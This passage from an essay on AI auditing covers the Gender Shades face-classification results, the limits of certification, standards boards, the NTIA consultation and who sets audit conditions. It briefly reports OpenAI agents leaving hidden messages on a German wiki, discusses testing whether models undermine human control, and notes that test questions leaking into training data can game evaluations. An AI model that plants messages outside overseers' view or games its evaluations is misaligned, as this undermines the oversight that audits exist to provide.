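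None of this contradicts the argument in premises. Cotra says the prerequisites for safety standards are missing, which is a reason not to issue clean verdicts about loss of control, but she rejects the idea that outsiders should wait. She puts evidence first, then standards, then verdicts, and that order seems right for a young science. A committee that wrote a pass rule today for "will not undermine human control" would have to guess what to measure.

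Starting with limited assurance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would not solve the problem, because limited assurance needs equally precise criteria.

Lawmakers can also get the order wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which includes third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. It concluded that the obligations the proposal lists have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state.

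A company that dislikes audits could abuse Cotra's position by arguing for years that the science is still too young. The best protection is to apply her argument only where it holds. Checking whether a log is complete or whether the hiring assistant gives the right deadline requires no new science, so immature methods in one area don't justify postponing audits in another.

### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They had no agreement with the companies that made them, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through each product's public interface.

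| Share of faces mislabelled | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The companies could have truthfully advertised accuracy of 88 to 94%, but darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Differences in photograph quality between countries did not fully explain the gap. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, yet all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women.

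The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. By August all three had released new versions, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, had gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points that month. Earlier results for Amazon and Kairos are unknown, so the comparison does not prove that publicity caused the improvements, but *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reasonably treats the case as evidence that publishing results by group can lead companies to change.

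The improvements were narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports October 2019 tests of products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon over gender labels, and on that task the gaps between groups were now 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, had a gap of 19.1 points. But when the products estimated age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, and their results were again worst for darker-skinned women.

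A company can fix exactly what the auditors measured and still sell a harmful product, so a buyer would have been badly mistaken to treat the good gender result as a certificate for face analysis in general. Several American bills and the memos behind them proposed using audits of this kind to accredit facial recognition, and Raji and colleagues wrote partly to warn against that. They also objected to gender classification itself, because labelling people as male or female excludes those who are neither and can harm transgender people even when the label is accurate.

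Fixing one problem can create another. To make its software work on a wider range of faces, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to take part in facial-recognition research.

### Finding a failure and certifying a system

*Gender Shades* could expose a failure with so little preparation because a claim of safety covers many cases, and failures in only some of them can disprove it. Suppose Microsoft had claimed that its product mislabelled at most 5% of any group. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so a product at that limit would have mislabelled about 14 of them. Microsoft's product mislabelled about 56, so the claim would have been false however the product performed on other photographs or tasks.

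In the same test, Microsoft's product made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the error rate for this group below roughly 0.8%, but only for well-lit official portraits. The result is not evidence about blurred pictures from a security camera. To certify the product for that use, an auditor would have to specify the use, collect suitable pictures and test the product on them.

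The table compares what the two jobs require.

| Condition | To refute a claim of safety | To support a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A product that people can identify | Every use and group that the verdict covers |
| Rights and standards | A failure that the claim rules out | Criteria for everything readers will rely on |
| Threat model | The one route that led to harm | All the routes that the verdict covers |
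| Verification | Proof that the failure happened in the real system | Proof that the evidence is complete as well as genuine |
| Pass rule | The limit stated in the claim | A limit and a sample size, both fixed in advance |

Outsiders are therefore well placed to find failures. Using only the open web, two researchers found the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. However much they searched, they could not have concluded that the agents had left no messages elsewhere.

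Refuting a claim still takes some care. One failure disproves "this never happens", but disproving "this happens in at most 2% of cases" takes enough failures to rule out bad luck. The failures also have to be real, and not the result of a wrong answer key, a fake copy of the product or settings that no customer uses.

People can also agree that a failure exists and disagree about its size. IBM reported that its new version mislabelled 3.46% of darker-skinned women on its own copy of the *Gender Shades* test, but outsiders measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Neither figure is false, and which one matters to a customer depends on whether they discard uncertain answers. Agreeing on the measure in advance would have avoided the dispute, but the fault was real even without that agreement.

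The best reason to let investigators start before the conditions are settled is that people can act on any serious failure they find. An investigation that finds nothing still produces evidence, but nobody should present the result as a pass.

### Standards boards

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards can do harm. Within a year, ChatGPT moved to a more powerful model, then gained the ability to read and create images, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the product could later do. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits had not tested for.

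A numerical limit can also become a target. If a rule allows a bias score of up to 5 and every further reduction costs money, a company has a reason to stop at 4.9. And once a test is public, its questions can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model.

One proposal is an independent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep audit methods up to date. It would be modeled partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions come up. The AI board would set broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add minimum rules where it could. Working groups would cover fields such as medicine and policing. Auditors would examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product, and would report serious failures even if the company fixed them before release.

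A board can keep changing its standards between audits without breaking the rule against changing them during an audit, as long as each audit uses one dated version. But a pass in 2027 and a pass in 2028 may not mean the same thing, so reports would have to name the version.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, is a harder problem. Manheim and colleagues want AI companies, auditors and regulators to push for the board together, so the companies would help found the body meant to restrain them. They concede that the board would not by itself solve capture. Industry funding could make this worse. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that some American proposals copy FINRA, the body through which brokerage firms regulate themselves, and assume that the industry will pay, which raises immediate concerns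 about conflicts of interest. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies have limited use and cannot replace public oversight.

The case for a board also depends mostly on comparisons with other industries. Nobody has compared AI audits under a standing board with AI audits under fixed standards. A board could not supply the missing science of loss of control, but it could decide when the evidence was good enough to write a standard.

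### The NTIA consultation

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecoms policy, asked the public how to make AI accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), respondents were divided over whether independent audits are possible before people agree on criteria for every aspect of a system. NTIA gave no numbers for either side.

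Respondents also disagreed about making audits compulsory. Some were frustrated by decades of self-regulation by technology companies. Others warned that audits can lead to box-ticking, industry capture or audit-washing. They agreed more about what audits need. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* reports that commenters wanted standards to provide common criteria, and named lack of access to AI systems as one of the main barriers.

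NTIA took a middle position. It recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, where the law allows. It thought audits should at least be able to check a company's claims about how well a system works, what its limits are and how the company controls it. Audits of broader qualities should ideally use standardised methods that others can repeat. This position fits the argument in premises fairly well, because a company's specific claim already supplies part of the standard, though the parties still have to settle the rest.

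NTIA suggested that, before standards exist, auditors document their work so that others can later judge it against new standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*. If an auditor tests the hiring assistant in 2026 and keeps the CVs, the settings and every ranking, someone in 2028 could apply a fairness standard written after the test to those records.

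This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but it has two limits. First, a later standard can't make up for details the auditor never recorded, such as the software version. Second, whoever writes the standard after the audit could shape it to suit the results. That danger is small if a public body writes the standard for a whole industry, but large if the vendor does.

### Who should set the conditions

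The auditee knows the system best and can usually say at once which tests are feasible, but it also has the strongest reason to choose conditions it already meets. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. The American trade union federation AFL-CIO told NTIA that certificates generally establish only that a developer followed guidelines, which the developer or its industry typically wrote.

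Auditors know what they can measure, but they may choose criteria that suit what they measure well. If the same firm writes the criteria and applies them, nobody independent has checked the criteria. Auditors can also grow too close to a company. In Krywko's article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls seating auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes. Such ties could influence which dangers an evaluator thinks worth testing, though they don't make a test result wrong.

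A regulator can compel companies to cooperate, and it answers to politicians whom voters can hold responsible. But governments often lack the expertise to turn laws into technical requirements quickly. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this the technical deficit. They contrast it with a democratic deficit, in which industry writes the technical standards and so makes value choices that public bodies should make. They propose a market in which private regulators, under government control, compete to oversee AI companies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

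The people a system affects often know about harms that nobody else has noticed. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam objected to the purpose of the city's model more than a year before its pilot failed, and a power test would give such people a say in the objective. But relying on them alone is risky because they may disagree, lack the time to read technical drafts or be unaware of a harm, as rejected applicants usually are. A company could also consult only the friendliest group. Still, Manheim and colleagues find that people harmed by algorithms rarely take part in writing standards, so too little influence is the more common problem.

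Leaving out the conditions can distort which harms an audit examines. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) adds that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

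The safest arrangement divides the decisions so that no party controls them all. For the hiring assistant, applicants and recruiters could name the harms that matter to them, including being penalized for career gaps. A regulator or standards board could decide how much of each harm is tolerable, since that is a public question. The auditor could turn those limits into tests and calculate the sample size. The vendor could supply facts about its software and object publicly to a test it thinks unfair, but could not veto it.

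Settling every condition is a lot of work for an audit of one employer's hiring software, so a regulator would do better to define the harms and limits once for all hiring tools and leave only the version, settings and dates to each audit. An AI company testing an unreleased model has no such template, and its users may not know the model exists. In that case, investigators should start before anyone has agreed on the conditions, publish what they find and leave a clear verdict for later.
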